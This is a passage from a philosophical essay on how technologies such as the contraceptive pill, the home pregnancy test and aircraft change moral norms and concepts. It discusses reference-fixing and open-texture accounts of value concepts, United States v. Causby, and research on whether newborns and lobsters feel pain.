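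The mechanisms can operate together, and their effects can spread. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade, who argues that contraception made it more acceptable to have a child outside marriage, even though it prevents births. In her account, contraception first weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage. Some of the unmarried people who then had sex used no contraception, or used it and conceived anyway, and as more of them had children, the stigma faded. The list of mechanisms gives examples of how a new means can affect moral views, but it doesn't show how often technology works through each mechanism or how much of any particular change each one explains.

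### The pill and the home pregnancy test

Danaher and Sætra use contraception as their main example of a change in the drawbacks of an action. Pregnancy was one of the reasons for the taboo on sex outside marriage. By the estimates they cite, effective contraception cut the risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% a year to less than 5%. People could then seek pleasure and intimacy with much less risk, and in many societies they stopped regarding sex outside marriage as shameful.

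This account explains why people's behaviour and norms might change, but not why the change was so distressing for many of them. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, imagine a world in which the pill goes on sale and people go from valuing chastity one year to valuing reproductive autonomy the next, adjusting as calmly as someone who has moved from the country to the city. They argue that real changes are disruptive when people become uncertain which values apply to their situation, or how to apply them. To find out how this happens, they looked at who was uncertain, about what, and when.

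The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Nickel and colleagues found that different groups then faced different questions. American adolescents who could use the pill had to work out what they thought of casual sex. Students and staff at a public university in California were unsure whether the campus health service should supply birth control. Some doctors argued that the pill was not a medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. It was also unclear whether family doctors or family planning clinics should have authority over it. Many Catholics softened their views on contraception during the 1960s, but others, especially those with more authority in the Church, still rejected it even within marriage. Black women had reason to distrust birth control programmes, given the history of white control over Black sexuality and coercion in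 clinics, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

Only some of these questions concern what a concept covers. The doctors who asked whether the pill was a medical treatment agreed about what it did. They were asking whether "treatment" includes a drug for healthy people. The adolescents were asking what to value, and the dispute about clinics was over who should decide. All of these questions arose because a drug had made one outcome easier to avoid.

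The home pregnancy test, which reached the public in the late 1970s, gave women a new means of finding out whether they were pregnant. Until then, a woman who wanted medical confirmation had to go to a doctor. In the recollections that the US National Institutes of Health collected, most women had taken the test alone and decided what to do before they told anyone. One user was glad to have known before her doctor did.

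Doctors worried, with some reason, that women would misread the tests, because the first kits were complicated to use. In 1976 a practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* to ask for legislation against "such potentially dangerous kits". The disagreement was also about authority, because a woman who already knew the result no longer needed a doctor to tell her. Buying a test was less private than using one. Some advice books and magazines associated the tests with promiscuity, and many women went to another town to buy one.

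Nickel and colleagues think that the pregnancy test contributed to a reinterpretation of pregnancy and parenthood, although nobody needed a new definition of "pregnant" to use it. A couple could begin to see themselves as parents earlier, and a woman could see her pregnancy as something to make a decision about before it was a medical matter. On this account, the responsibilities that people attached to pregnancy changed even though the biological conditions for being pregnant did not.

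Nickel and colleagues report that the record of uncertainty begins well after each technology appeared, sometimes several years later. It also ends, even where public controversy continues. People may have found answers they could accept, or the subject may have become so political that they no longer recorded their private doubts. The people who had to decide whether to use or offer a technology were the first to feel uncertain, while people less directly involved tended to take fixed positions. This suggests that the makers of a new product may learn little about its moral effects from public debate at its launch, although the letter of 1976 shows that objections can come early. The evidence is thin, since it consists of letters, interviews and recollections, which show that some people were uncertain but not how many. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that their cases (the third is brain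 death) come from a narrow range of subjects and a short period.

### Do concepts have to change when morality does?

Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms link a technology to a moral effect without a separate step for concepts. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) propose adding this step, arguing that a new option or burden affects moral norms through the concepts people use to interpret it. In vitro fertilisation, which led to its first birth in 1978, gave infertile couples, same-sex couples and single people new ways to have children. People debated these options in terms of "reproductive autonomy", a concept already familiar from disputes over abortion and contraception, and some presented access as a right. If people had described the same options as "manufacturing children", the norms might have developed differently.

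Hopster and colleagues distinguish three theses about how closely concepts and moral change are connected:

- **Weak.** Concepts often play a part in moral change, but not always. Smartphones led people to expect quick replies, and this expectation may have spread as a mere habit.
- **Moderate.** Moral change always involves a change in how moral concepts apply. The expectation of quick replies becomes a moral change only when people start to think that they have a duty to respond.
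- **Strong.** Moral change requires the concepts themselves to change. When people extend "ownership" to objects in a virtual world, they end up with a different concept, such as "digital ownership".

Hopster and colleagues call the moderate thesis plausible but do not fully defend any of the three theses. They also note that concepts can prevent change. For example, people who insist that only humans can have moral rights may go on treating robots as equipment, however capable the robots become.

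The moderate thesis is plausible largely because of a definition. A shift in behaviour that involves no moral concept does not count as a moral change "properly understood", so no example could refute the claim that moral change always involves concepts. The thesis also counts "permissible" and "duty" among the concepts whose application may change. When people concluded that they should stop using CFC sprays, "permissible" no longer applied to using them. But a cheap, reliable lobster stunner might equally make it impermissible to boil a lobster without stunning it first. By this standard, every discovery about means that changes what people ought to do also changes the application of a moral concept, and the distinction between the two kinds of discovery disappears.

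Keeping the distinction requires specifying which concept a finding is supposed to affect. Almost any important finding about effects will change verdicts on acts, such as "permissible" and "harmful", so it is more informative to ask about the concepts behind the verdicts, such as "pain" or "person". A concept can also come to apply to more cases while its application conditions stay the same. Hopster and colleagues describe the moderate thesis as a claim about changed application conditions, but their example of a duty to respond requires only that the concept of duty apply to a new case. People may have believed all along that they had a duty to meet reasonable expectations, and smartphones made it reasonable to expect a quick reply.

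The strong thesis makes a more substantial claim, and the ozone case seems to count against it. Many people came to think it wrong to use a product they had considered harmless, yet "harmful" meant the same after 1974 as before. A defender could reply that people were applying an old norm to a new fact, and that this isn't a moral change. The defender may be right, but then needs a way to recognise a moral change without first checking whether a concept has changed. Otherwise the strong thesis will also be true by definition. The defender could also reply that any concept changes when it covers a new case, but that would make the strong thesis hard to distinguish from the moderate one.

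It may be better to treat conceptual change as a matter of degree. In *Dynamic ethics*, Wibren van der Burg distinguishes moral changes that extend and refine existing views from more radical ones. He puts the acceptance of IVF and the growing concern for animals in the first group, and considers sexual morality probably the most extreme example of change.

### Could the underlying values have stayed the same?

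Sexual norms might change radically without any change in the values behind them. Suppose that people in 1950 valued intimacy and also wanted every child to have parents who could look after it. They might well have condemned sex outside marriage while they lacked reliable contraception, but once they had it, they could accept such sex and still hold both values. Only their circumstances would have changed, as they did for the Arctic parents in Rachels and Rachels's example, who killed infants when they could not carry or feed them all. Some psychological theories rule out new values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz held that all people share the same ten basic values, so only the relative importance of each can change.

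Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, applies a version of this idea to the Netherlands. When the pill arrived there around 1963, traditional sexual morality was still the official norm, but many people's own values had already begun to shift. The pill changed the consequences of acting on those values, and as more people did so, the norm gave way. Van de Poel emphasises that the condom had allowed casual sex since the Middle Ages without changing the norm, so a technical means was not enough by itself.

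Dutch family doctors are a particularly clear case. They had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the available ones often failed, and they did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was reliable enough that they expected it to reduce abortions, so they could prescribe it without giving up their objection to abortion. Hume's traveller likewise takes another route to the same fruit on learning that the first one fails.

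A norm can also collapse even though hardly anyone changes their mind about it. Van de Poel draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who describes how people who privately dislike a norm may all go on obeying it for fear of disapproval, because each believes that the others support it. Surveys in several countries, including Sudan and Burkina Faso, have found that female genital cutting is far more common than support for it would suggest. Anything that lets people break such a norm at less risk, or find out what their neighbours think, could end it quickly. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point about duelling in Britain. Many people had argued that duelling was immoral while gentlemen were still fighting duels, so when it ended in the nineteenth century, practice was at least partly catching up with views people already held.

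Van de Poel then asks whether what is morally acceptable changed, not just what people thought acceptable. He sees nothing about the pill that would have justified such a change. He seems to dismiss the possibility too quickly. The risk of pregnancy fell sharply, and if casual sex had been wrong partly because it risked creating a child whom nobody could care for, that part of the objection no longer held in many cases. Van de Poel could answer that the underlying standard, not to create a child one cannot care for, stayed the same. What is acceptable can change while the standard stays the same, because "reckless" is a causal concept like "harmful". What counts as reckless depends on the risks, which a new technology can change.

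### What evidence would separate the two readings?

If the pill changed only the risks of sex, people's views of sex outside marriage should depend on those risks wherever they vary. One test is what people before 1960 thought of an unmarried couple who had sex and were known to be infertile. Anyone who objected only to the risk of pregnancy would not have objected to them. If most people condemned them too, they disapproved of the sex itself (or feared that exceptions would weaken a useful rule), and later tolerance would suggest that their values had changed. Another test is what happens when a risk returns, for example because a country restricts contraception or an incurable sexually transmitted disease appears. If the old disapproval comes back, the values behind it were probably there all along. If it does not, the result is less clear, because people can stay tolerant out of habit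 after the reason for their tolerance has gone.

Another test of whether values have changed, like the earlier one with the cook and the pigs, is whether people also judge differently acts whose consequences are the same as before. Nickel and colleagues mention the claim that the pill made people more permissive about homosexuality. Sex between two men carries no risk of pregnancy, so if the pill did have this effect, it must have changed more than the consequences of an act. It might have encouraged people to think of sex as valuable apart from reproduction. But attitudes to homosexuality had many other causes, and a shift that happened at the same time would not show that the pill contributed to it. Stronger evidence would be that attitudes changed first where the pill became available earlier.

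Surveys could help distinguish a change in values from a change in the fear of disapproval if they asked people separately what they thought and what they believed others thought. If only the fear had changed, answers to the second question should shift while answers to the first stay much the same. The Dutch evidence that private values were changing before 1963 suggests that values did change but that the pill did not start the process, so it fits neither reading neatly.

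Attitudes to accidental pregnancy are the best candidate for a change of values that the pill itself caused. Van de Poel, citing a 2000 article by Evert Ketting, reports that the pill did not reduce the Dutch abortion rate much, although the doctors had expected it to. Ketting's explanation was that people came to see having children as something to plan, and so became less willing to accept unplanned pregnancies. Women had once ended only pregnancies they very much did not want, but now more of them ended pregnancies that were merely unintended. If this is right, having a reliable way to prevent accidental pregnancy made people judge it more harshly.

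The evidence for it is not secure. Nickel and colleagues list a fall in the number of abortions among the effects of the pill in many countries, citing the same article by Ketting. Even a steady abortion rate could have other explanations, such as people having more sex or abortions becoming easier to get. Settling the matter would require knowing how many accidental pregnancies there were before and after the pill, and what share of them women chose to end when abortion was equally easy to get.

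## When a value concept meets a new kind of case, is the answer found or decided?

People who know all the chemistry of CFCs can still disagree about whether using one spray can among 2.3 billion is harmful. They may be missing a fact of some other kind, or there may be no answer to find until somebody decides what "harmful" covers.

Philosophers have developed three accounts of such cases. On the reference-fixing view, a word stands for whatever kind of thing its standard examples belong to, so the answer already exists and research may uncover it. On the open-texture view, a word's past use leaves some unforeseen cases unsettled, and somebody has to decide them. On the function-preserving view, people should extend a concept in whatever way lets it keep serving its purpose.

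### Words that stand for a hidden nature

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can use a word competently for centuries without knowing what makes it apply. Speakers use "water" to mean whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples they point to in rivers and cups. Chemists later found that this stuff is H₂O. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. On his account, a traveller who called it water in 1750 would have been wrong, although no chemist of the time could have shown it.

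*Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences* (McAllister, 2026) describes the same order of events in physics. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. André-Marie Ampère explained the effect by a law of force and Michael Faraday by fields, and physicists did not fit it fully into electrodynamics until the 1880s. Throughout that time they could all reproduce the effect, so they knew their theories were about the same thing.

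If "pain" works like "water", people fix its meaning by reference to their own pains, and lobsters either have states of that kind or they don't. People who make an application-changing discovery are then learning a fact. This view explains why people run experiments on lobsters and how a whole society can be wrong about which animals suffer. If usage alone settled what "pain" covers, a society that had always denied that lobsters feel pain could not have been mistaken.

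Richard Boyd extended this approach to moral words in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He suggested that "good" stands for a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and control over one's own life, and that tend to support one another. The word refers to this cluster because, over time, the cluster influences what people call good. People can therefore learn what is good even if they start with some false beliefs about it, much as they did with water. Boyd compared such clusters to biological species, whose members share many features although no single feature is essential. He accepted that clusters have borderline cases that no further fact settles, so even his version leaves some room for decisions.

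Wentworth and Lorell noted that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the hypothesis that only a small part of the information about most physical systems matters to anything far away from them, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries of that part. If so, the things people call pain are more likely to form a single kind, although even a concept that every mind learned could have unclear boundaries.

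The samples a word is applied to can also turn out to be of more than one kind. Mineralogists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People kept calling both jade, but they could have reserved the word for one, and the mineralogical facts didn't require either choice.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different problem for Boyd. They imagined a planet like Putnam's, on which a different set of properties influences what people call "good". If moral words worked like "water", visitors from Earth and the planet's inhabitants would be talking about different things, just as H₂O and XYZ are different. Yet if the inhabitants said it was good to break a promise and the visitors said it was not, most people would take this for a real disagreement about what to do. A realist can answer that intuitions about imaginary planets are poor evidence,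 or that both groups use the word to guide action and are trying to refer to the same thing. The second answer gives up part of the comparison with water, because what the word refers to now depends partly on how people use it as well as on the samples.

### Cases that nobody had in mind

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 essay, *Verifiability*. He asked what people would say of a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had died. They might call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and their past use of "cat" would not determine which. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over small piles of sand. People don't hesitate to call ordinary cats "cats", but they could still be unsure whether the word applies in a situation they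 had never imagined.

Waismann also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. On the reference-fixing view, if the atoms have 79 protons, the substance is gold, and chemists have learned something surprising about gold. This answer works because gold has a hidden nature that people were willing to treat as decisive.

The reply doesn't work for an example from H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law. A rule forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars. No laboratory could settle the matter by discovering the hidden nature of vehicles. Hart thought that lawmakers leave such gaps because they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and have not worked out what they want in the ones they don't foresee. Those who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but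 they may never have asked how much quiet they would give up to let children enjoy toy cars. When a child brings a toy car to the park, somebody has to weigh quiet against the children's enjoyment for the first time.

The charity trustees who wondered whether their pledge covered crabs may be in this position, because the founders may have had no intention about crabs. On the open-texture view, the earlier use of the words doesn't determine whether the pledge covers them, so the trustees have to decide. Their choice isn't therefore arbitrary, because they can make it for good or bad reasons and others can criticise them for it.

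### What is the concept for?

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied to Hart that people need to know what a rule is for to apply it, even when its words seem clear. Suppose some citizens want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it won't make noise or run anyone over. Fuller thought one could not say whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was supposed to achieve.

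In *The Dynamics of Scientific Concepts*, Brigandt makes a similar proposal about science. He divides a concept's content into what the concept refers to, the inferences and explanations it supports (roughly its definition), and the goal scientists pursue by using it. Scientists use the concept of natural selection, for instance, to account for adaptation. Any of the three can change, but the goal helps determine when scientists are right to change a definition.

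Some concepts are useful without a clear boundary. Biologists disagree about how to define an "evolutionary novelty", such as the first jaw or the first feather, because every structure has precursors and the difference between a new structure and a modified old one may be a matter of degree. Brigandt argues that this disagreement does little harm, since the concept mainly serves to mark out a problem and bring together the fossil experts, geneticists and others needed to solve it. Value concepts often have to settle particular cases as well as guide research. A judge asked whether a chimpanzee is a legal person has to rule on the question even if the boundary of the concept is unclear.

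The function-preserving view can be compatible with the other two. Sometimes only one way of extending a concept preserves its function, and people can find it by working out the consequences of each option. If several ways would preserve it, or if the concept has two functions that now require different extensions, people have to choose. The view is also partly a recommendation, because people may extend a concept in a way that stops it from serving its function.

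### Who owned the air above a chicken farm

An old common-law maxim held that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. This caused little trouble before people could fly. Once there were aeroplanes, the maxim implied that landowners could forbid anyone to fly over their land at any height.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Causby* (1946) concerned a 2.8-acre chicken farm near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, army and navy planes, including four-engined bombers, used a glide path that crossed the farm at 83 feet, 18 feet above its tallest tree. The noise and the glare of the planes' lights kept the owners, the Causby family, awake. About 150 chickens died by flying into the walls in fright, and the Causbys had to give up the business. They argued that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation under the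 Constitution's Fifth Amendment.

The government replied that Congress had given the public a right to fly through the navigable airspace, and that landowners do not own air they have never occupied with a building or anything else. The Court rejected the old maxim because it would make every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. "Common sense revolts at the idea," Justice William Douglas wrote. But he also held that owners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, because otherwise they could not put up buildings, plant trees or run fences. He reasoned that if the government had built an elevated railway over the farm at the height of the planes, it would clearly have taken property, even if none of the supports stood on the Causbys' ground. He held that low and frequent flights were also a taking if they interfered directly with the use of the land.

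This reasoning fits the function-preserving view closely. Owning land lets people live on it, farm it and build on it, which requires some of the air above it but not all. The Court kept landowners' rights to the air they needed and gave up the rights that would have stopped aviation.

The purpose of ownership did not settle every question. The Court declined to say how high the immediate reaches above the land extend. It also sent the case back to the lower court, which had awarded $2,000 without specifying how often, how low or in what kind of aircraft the government had acquired the right to fly, or whether that right was permanent. Justice Hugo Black accepted much the same account of the noise, the lights and the dead chickens, but denied that any of it amounted to "taking" property. He compared the planes to noisy cars on a highway, which no one would say take possession of the houses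 beside it. At best, he thought, the family had an ordinary claim for damage or nuisance, and Congress should be free to work out landowners' rights as air travel grew. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Douglas's colleagues had expected a narrow opinion from him, and it is still unclear why he wrote such a broad one.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses the case to show what information an AI system would need to act on human values. Economists often model a person's values as preferences inferred from choices, without asking about the reasons behind them. A system built this way might record that people want ownership of land to extend indefinitely upwards. It would not record why, so it could not determine what to do when aircraft arrive. Sotala suggests that the law changed because the new rule allowed air travel without harming landowners much, and a system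 has to represent such reasons to reach the same judgment.

Sotala proposes that concepts reflect what an agent needs. In one example, a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games came to represent some positions as similar because they were about equally valuable, even when they looked different on the screen. If human concepts form in a similar way, their boundaries depend partly on what people are trying to do, and an invention that changes what people can do may move those boundaries.

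Sotala's summary leaves out that the Court agreed with the Causbys that there had been a taking. A system that had learned only that ownership should not obstruct air travel would have ruled against them. To reach the Court's answer, it would have needed to know what the old rule did for landowners and to notice that planes flying at 83 feet stopped the rule from doing it.

The view that new kinds of cases call for decisions fits property law well. A ruling about airspace helps determine who owns it, whereas a ruling can't determine whether a lobster feels anything.

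### Did the concept change, or only its application?

After the ruling, Americans either had a new concept of ownership or kept the old one and changed their view of what it covered. Löhr (2023) asks which of these happens with new technologies in general, in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* A conception is a particular interpretation of a concept. In the best-known example, from John Rawls, people share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of it, and Rawls's own was "justice as fairness".

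Whether the answer is found or decided affects what a disagreement is about. Eklund (2023) points out in *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering* that two conflicting theories can in principle use the same concept and differ about what falls under it, although on many views it is natural to think that their concepts are not quite the same. Suppose a cook says lobsters feel no pain and a biologist says they do. If they share a concept of pain, at most one of them is right. If the cook means a state that only a human kind of brain can produce and the biologist means any unpleasant feeling, they may both be right, but they still have to settle which concept should guide how lobsters are cooked.

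Löhr argues that philosophers of technology don't need to decide when one concept becomes another, because they can study changes in the inferences that connect concepts, and these changes are what may disrupt a society. Before aircraft, "she owns this field" supported the inference "she may forbid anyone to pass above it". It no longer does, but it still supports "she may forbid her neighbour to build a balcony over it". A pilot needs to know which inferences have changed, but doesn't need to know whether "ownership" is still the same concept.

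This is a practical way to describe a change, but it doesn't show whether the change was a correction. If people stop inferring "it feels no pain" from "it has no backbone", the old inference may have been wrong all along, or they may only have adopted a different rule for using the word "pain".

Philosophers call a challenge to existing concepts a conceptual disruption. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) distinguishes three forms. In a gap, people have no suitable concept for something new. For example, "giving birth" would not quite describe taking a baby out of an artificial womb, since birth involves a second living being. In an overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit, as when a social robot strikes people as alive although they know it is a machine. In a misalignment, a concept seems to fit, but using it goes against values that people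 would hold on reflection. Some critics of humanlike robots fear that people will extend moral concern to the robots in this way.

Other philosophers prefer to speak of conflict instead of overlap, because two concepts can overlap harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do when both apply to a brown dog. A conflict arises when a known fact contradicts something that people take for granted in using a concept. Astronomers had assumed that there were only a few planets, and then telescopes revealed many objects like Pluto beyond Neptune. These observations did not settle what to call the objects, so in 2006 astronomers voted for a definition that requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The definition excluded Pluto, which they put in a new category of dwarf planets.

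The same case can involve more than one form of disruption. Once ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, two incompatible concepts seemed to apply to some people, while others saw a condition that needed a new name. Hopster et al. accept that people may dispute which description fits. They also note that a disruption depends on the concepts a community starts with. A lifelike robot may not trouble people who already ascribe agency to artefacts, and legal rights for a river seem less strange to the Māori than to most Western lawyers.

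Misalignments are the hardest disruptions to notice. Gaps and conflicts usually make people stop and ask what to say, but in a misalignment the concept fits too easily for people to question it.

### Pain and person

Pain suits the reference-fixing view better than most value concepts do, though for a different reason than water does. Kripke thought that a state that feels exactly like pain is pain, whatever the nerves are doing, whereas a liquid can seem exactly like water and be something else. If he was right, how pain feels is its nature, and there is a fact about whether lobsters have such feelings even if no experiment can establish it directly.

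If a lobster had a feeling as bad as a burn, cooks would have the same reason to spare it whatever mechanism produced the feeling. This would be true even if the nature of pain were the brain mechanism that produces it in humans. Lobsters have no cerebral cortex, so if that mechanism requires one, they could not be in pain, just as XYZ cannot be water. But few people would care that the word "pain" strictly applied only to mammals if lobsters had a feeling just as bad.

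Preserving the concept's function gives the same answer, as long as that function is to identify states that are bad for the creature that has them. A factory might find it useful to say that its robots feel pain when they detect damage, so that workers treat them gently. But the claim would still be false if the robots felt nothing.

The concept of pain may still have open texture at its edges. Some animals could have states so faint that they are neither clearly unpleasant nor clearly neutral, and people would have to decide whether to call these pain. That question is narrower than whether lobsters feel anything at all, and it matters less because the disputed states would be only slightly bad.

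"Person" is harder. Its standard samples are healthy adult humans, who belong to one species, can reason and plan, and live among others who hold them responsible for what they do. A human embryo has only the first of these features. A chimpanzee lacks the first but has some of the others to a degree. We cannot tell from these samples which feature matters, because every sample has all of them.

McAllister gives a reason to doubt that science will find a hidden nature of persons. He argues that actions, roles and institutions are what they are partly because of the meanings people give them. Washing, anointing or cutting hair is a ritual only if the participants understand it as one, so an observer who recorded only bodily movements would not have identified a ritual. Similarly, neuroscientists who study religious experience must first rely on what people say to identify prayer or conversion.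 If they drop those descriptions, they end up studying attention or emotion in general. McAllister concludes that we should not expect a discovery in the human sciences to replace persons and reasons with something deeper, the way germ theory replaced "bad air".

His argument counts mainly against the hope that scientists could examine clear examples of persons, find what they have in common, and then test embryos and chimpanzees for it. It does not show that every question about persons calls for a decision, because people can interpret a practice well or badly, and an interpretation might reveal that consistency requires them to include a case they had left out. He also does not discuss moral status, which may depend on facts about what a being can feel or understand, and no one's interpretation creates those facts.

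The function-preserving view runs into a different problem with "person", which has several functions. It marks who has rights, whom others may blame and who can make a contract. These go together in most adults, but infants have rights without being blamed for what they do, and a company can sign a contract but cannot suffer. Each function could have its own concept, but people would still have to decide which rights go with which concept. Some functions are also not worth preserving. Laws that treated enslaved people as property served slaveholders, and a better concept of a person had to stop serving that purpose.

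### Would fully informed judges agree?

One way to compare the views is to imagine competent judges who know every relevant fact, reason well and have no personal interest in the answer. They should probably converge if the answer is there to be found. If past use leaves the case open, they might keep disagreeing without any of them being mistaken. Nobody can run this test in full, but it helps to interpret actual disagreements.

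The result depends on what counts as a relevant fact. Judges who know everything about a lobster's nerves and behaviour but not what it feels may disagree about its pain simply because their evidence is incomplete. If they also knew what it felt, they would have little left to dispute.

Judges who accepted every fact of embryology, by contrast, might still disagree about whether an embryo is a person. Their disagreement would have at least four possible explanations:

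- They use different concepts of a person, so they are partly talking past each other.
- They share a concept that leaves the case open.
- They agree about what a person is but use the word to express different views about how the embryo should be treated.
- There is a moral fact that some of them have failed to grasp, although they know all the others.

If the judges agreed on a full description of the embryo that avoided the word "person", we could see whether they still wanted different laws or had been arguing mostly about a word. The fourth explanation is the hardest to rule out, because a moral realist can say that the judges were not fully informed if they did not know the moral fact. To keep this reply from explaining away every disagreement, the realist should say in advance what would help judges see such a fact, and then check whether judges who had that help came to agree.

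Judges might agree because they had the same education, or because they adopted a convention for convenience, as the astronomers did with Pluto, so their agreement would not prove that they had found the answer. Better evidence would be communities that started with different concepts, and had no need to coordinate, reaching the same answer as they learned more. On the reference-fixing view, we should expect this for pain. If the open-texture view is right about "person", separate communities could learn the same facts and still settle on different boundaries.

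The *Causby* judges largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about what to call them, which looks like open texture. But Black also worried that a constitutional ruling would restrict what Congress could do, so part of the dispute was over who should decide. In practice, disagreements about concepts are often mixed with disagreements about consequences and authority, and their persistence alone is weak evidence for any one account.

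### Predicting a fact and predicting a choice

Forecasting what a value concept will turn out to cover requires different evidence under each of these views. On the reference-fixing view, the forecaster has to predict a fact, such as whether lobsters feel pain, so the useful evidence is about nerves and behaviour. The forecaster can be right about lobsters even if the public never agrees. On the open-texture view, people will choose what the concept covers, so it is more useful to know who will make that choice, by what procedure, and what they want.

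A probability also means something different when the answer is found than when it is decided. When the cook learned that lobsters had a 0.5 chance of feeling pain, he had a reason to count the possible harm at half weight. Learning that a committee had a 0.5 chance of voting to extend the word "pain" to lobsters would give him no such reason, unless the vote was evidence of what lobsters feel.

Knowing what a concept is used for often makes it possible to predict part of how it will be applied to a new case. In 1940 a forecaster could have been fairly sure that courts would not let every landowner stop planes at any height, because no airline could have operated under such a rule. The forecaster would have found it much harder to predict that the owners of a chicken farm would win a case over bombers flying at 83 feet. The government made the owners' case easier by conceding, during oral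 argument, that flights which made land uninhabitable would be a taking. Five justices then accepted that a partial loss counted as well, and two did not, a result that no one could have worked out from knowledge of aircraft alone.

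## What happened when research reached the concept of pain?

Pain is the best candidate for a value concept whose boundaries scientists can discover. Most research into whether newborn babies feel pain took place in the 1980s, and most research into whether crabs and lobsters do has taken place since 2008. Neither babies nor crustaceans can say what they feel, so researchers had to rely on evidence from nerves, hormones and behaviour.

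A person or animal can respond to an injury without feeling anything. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, such as heat, acid or a cut, through receptors called nociceptors. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who touches a hot stove. The hand starts to pull back before the person feels anything, so pain cannot cause that movement. A baby or a crab that pulls away from a pinprick has therefore shown nociception, but may or may not be in pain.

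### Surgery on newborns before 1987

Many doctors once believed that newborns could not feel pain. In *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (1988), a review first published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987, Anand and Hickey traced this belief to several arguments. Early studies of development had concluded that a newborn's reactions to painful stimuli did not involve the cerebral cortex. Many of a newborn's nerve fibres also lack a full coat of myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve signals. Some writers thought that babies, having no memories of pain, could not interpret it as adults do. Others suggested that babies had a high pain threshold to protect them during birth.

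Surgeons often operated accordingly. In preterm babies, a blood vessel near the heart that should close soon after birth may stay open, and a surgeon may have to tie it off. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s that 77% of newborns who had this operation received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide. Nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic, and muscle relaxants paralyse a patient without relieving pain. A paralysed baby cannot cry or pull away, so the surgeon would have seen few outward signs of pain.

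Some doctors withheld stronger drugs for reasons other than a belief that babies felt nothing. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (Anand, Sippell and colleagues, 1988) attributed the practice to worries about the side effects of anaesthetics in newborns. According to *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, some people thought pain relief unnecessary because the baby would not remember the pain.

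Doctors might have given a baby the same weak anaesthetic for any of these reasons, but the reasons correspond to different terms in the formula for expected value. A doctor who feared side effects had a view about P, the likely results of giving the drug. A doctor who thought newborns could not feel pain had a view about c, what the concept covers. A doctor who accepted that babies felt pain but thought it unimportant because they would forget it had a view about V.

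### A trial about stress hormones

Kanwaljeet Anand, who did much of the research that changed this practice, began by studying metabolism rather than pain. In *Studies on the hormonal regulation of fuel metabolism in the human newborn*, Anand, Brown and colleagues (1985) studied how surgery affects the hormones that control the body's use of fuel. They took blood from 38 newborns before their operations and several times in the day afterwards, and found that adrenaline and noradrenaline rose significantly. According to the summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*, he was surprised to find that the babies' metabolic stress response was three times that of adults. He then looked into the origin of the idea that babies don't feel pain, and only later studied their pain responses more closely.

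Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987) then ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*. They studied 16 babies who were having the open blood vessel tied off. All received nitrous oxide and curare, a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

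The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger changes in adrenaline, noradrenaline, glucagon and several steroid hormones, and in blood glucose, lactate and pyruvate. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more 3-methylhistidine, a product of muscle breakdown. They had circulatory and metabolic complications that the fentanyl group did not. The researchers concluded that preventing the stress response with fentanyl might improve recovery. Each group had eight babies, so the trial could show a large hormonal difference more reliably than it could estimate how many complications the drug would prevent.

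The trial was a discovery about means because it suggested that a known drug could make an operation safer. Even a surgeon certain that newborns feel nothing would have had a reason to use fentanyl. The trial was also evidence about whether "pain" applies to newborns. Fentanyl relieves pain in adults, and if it also suppresses a baby's response to surgery, that response probably begins with the same kind of nerve signals as adult pain. But this evidence was less direct than the evidence about recovery, since an opioid might suppress a hormonal reflex in a baby who felt nothing.

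The trial's abstract discusses stress and recovery without mentioning pain. Anand's 2019 retrospective on the same trial is titled *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*.

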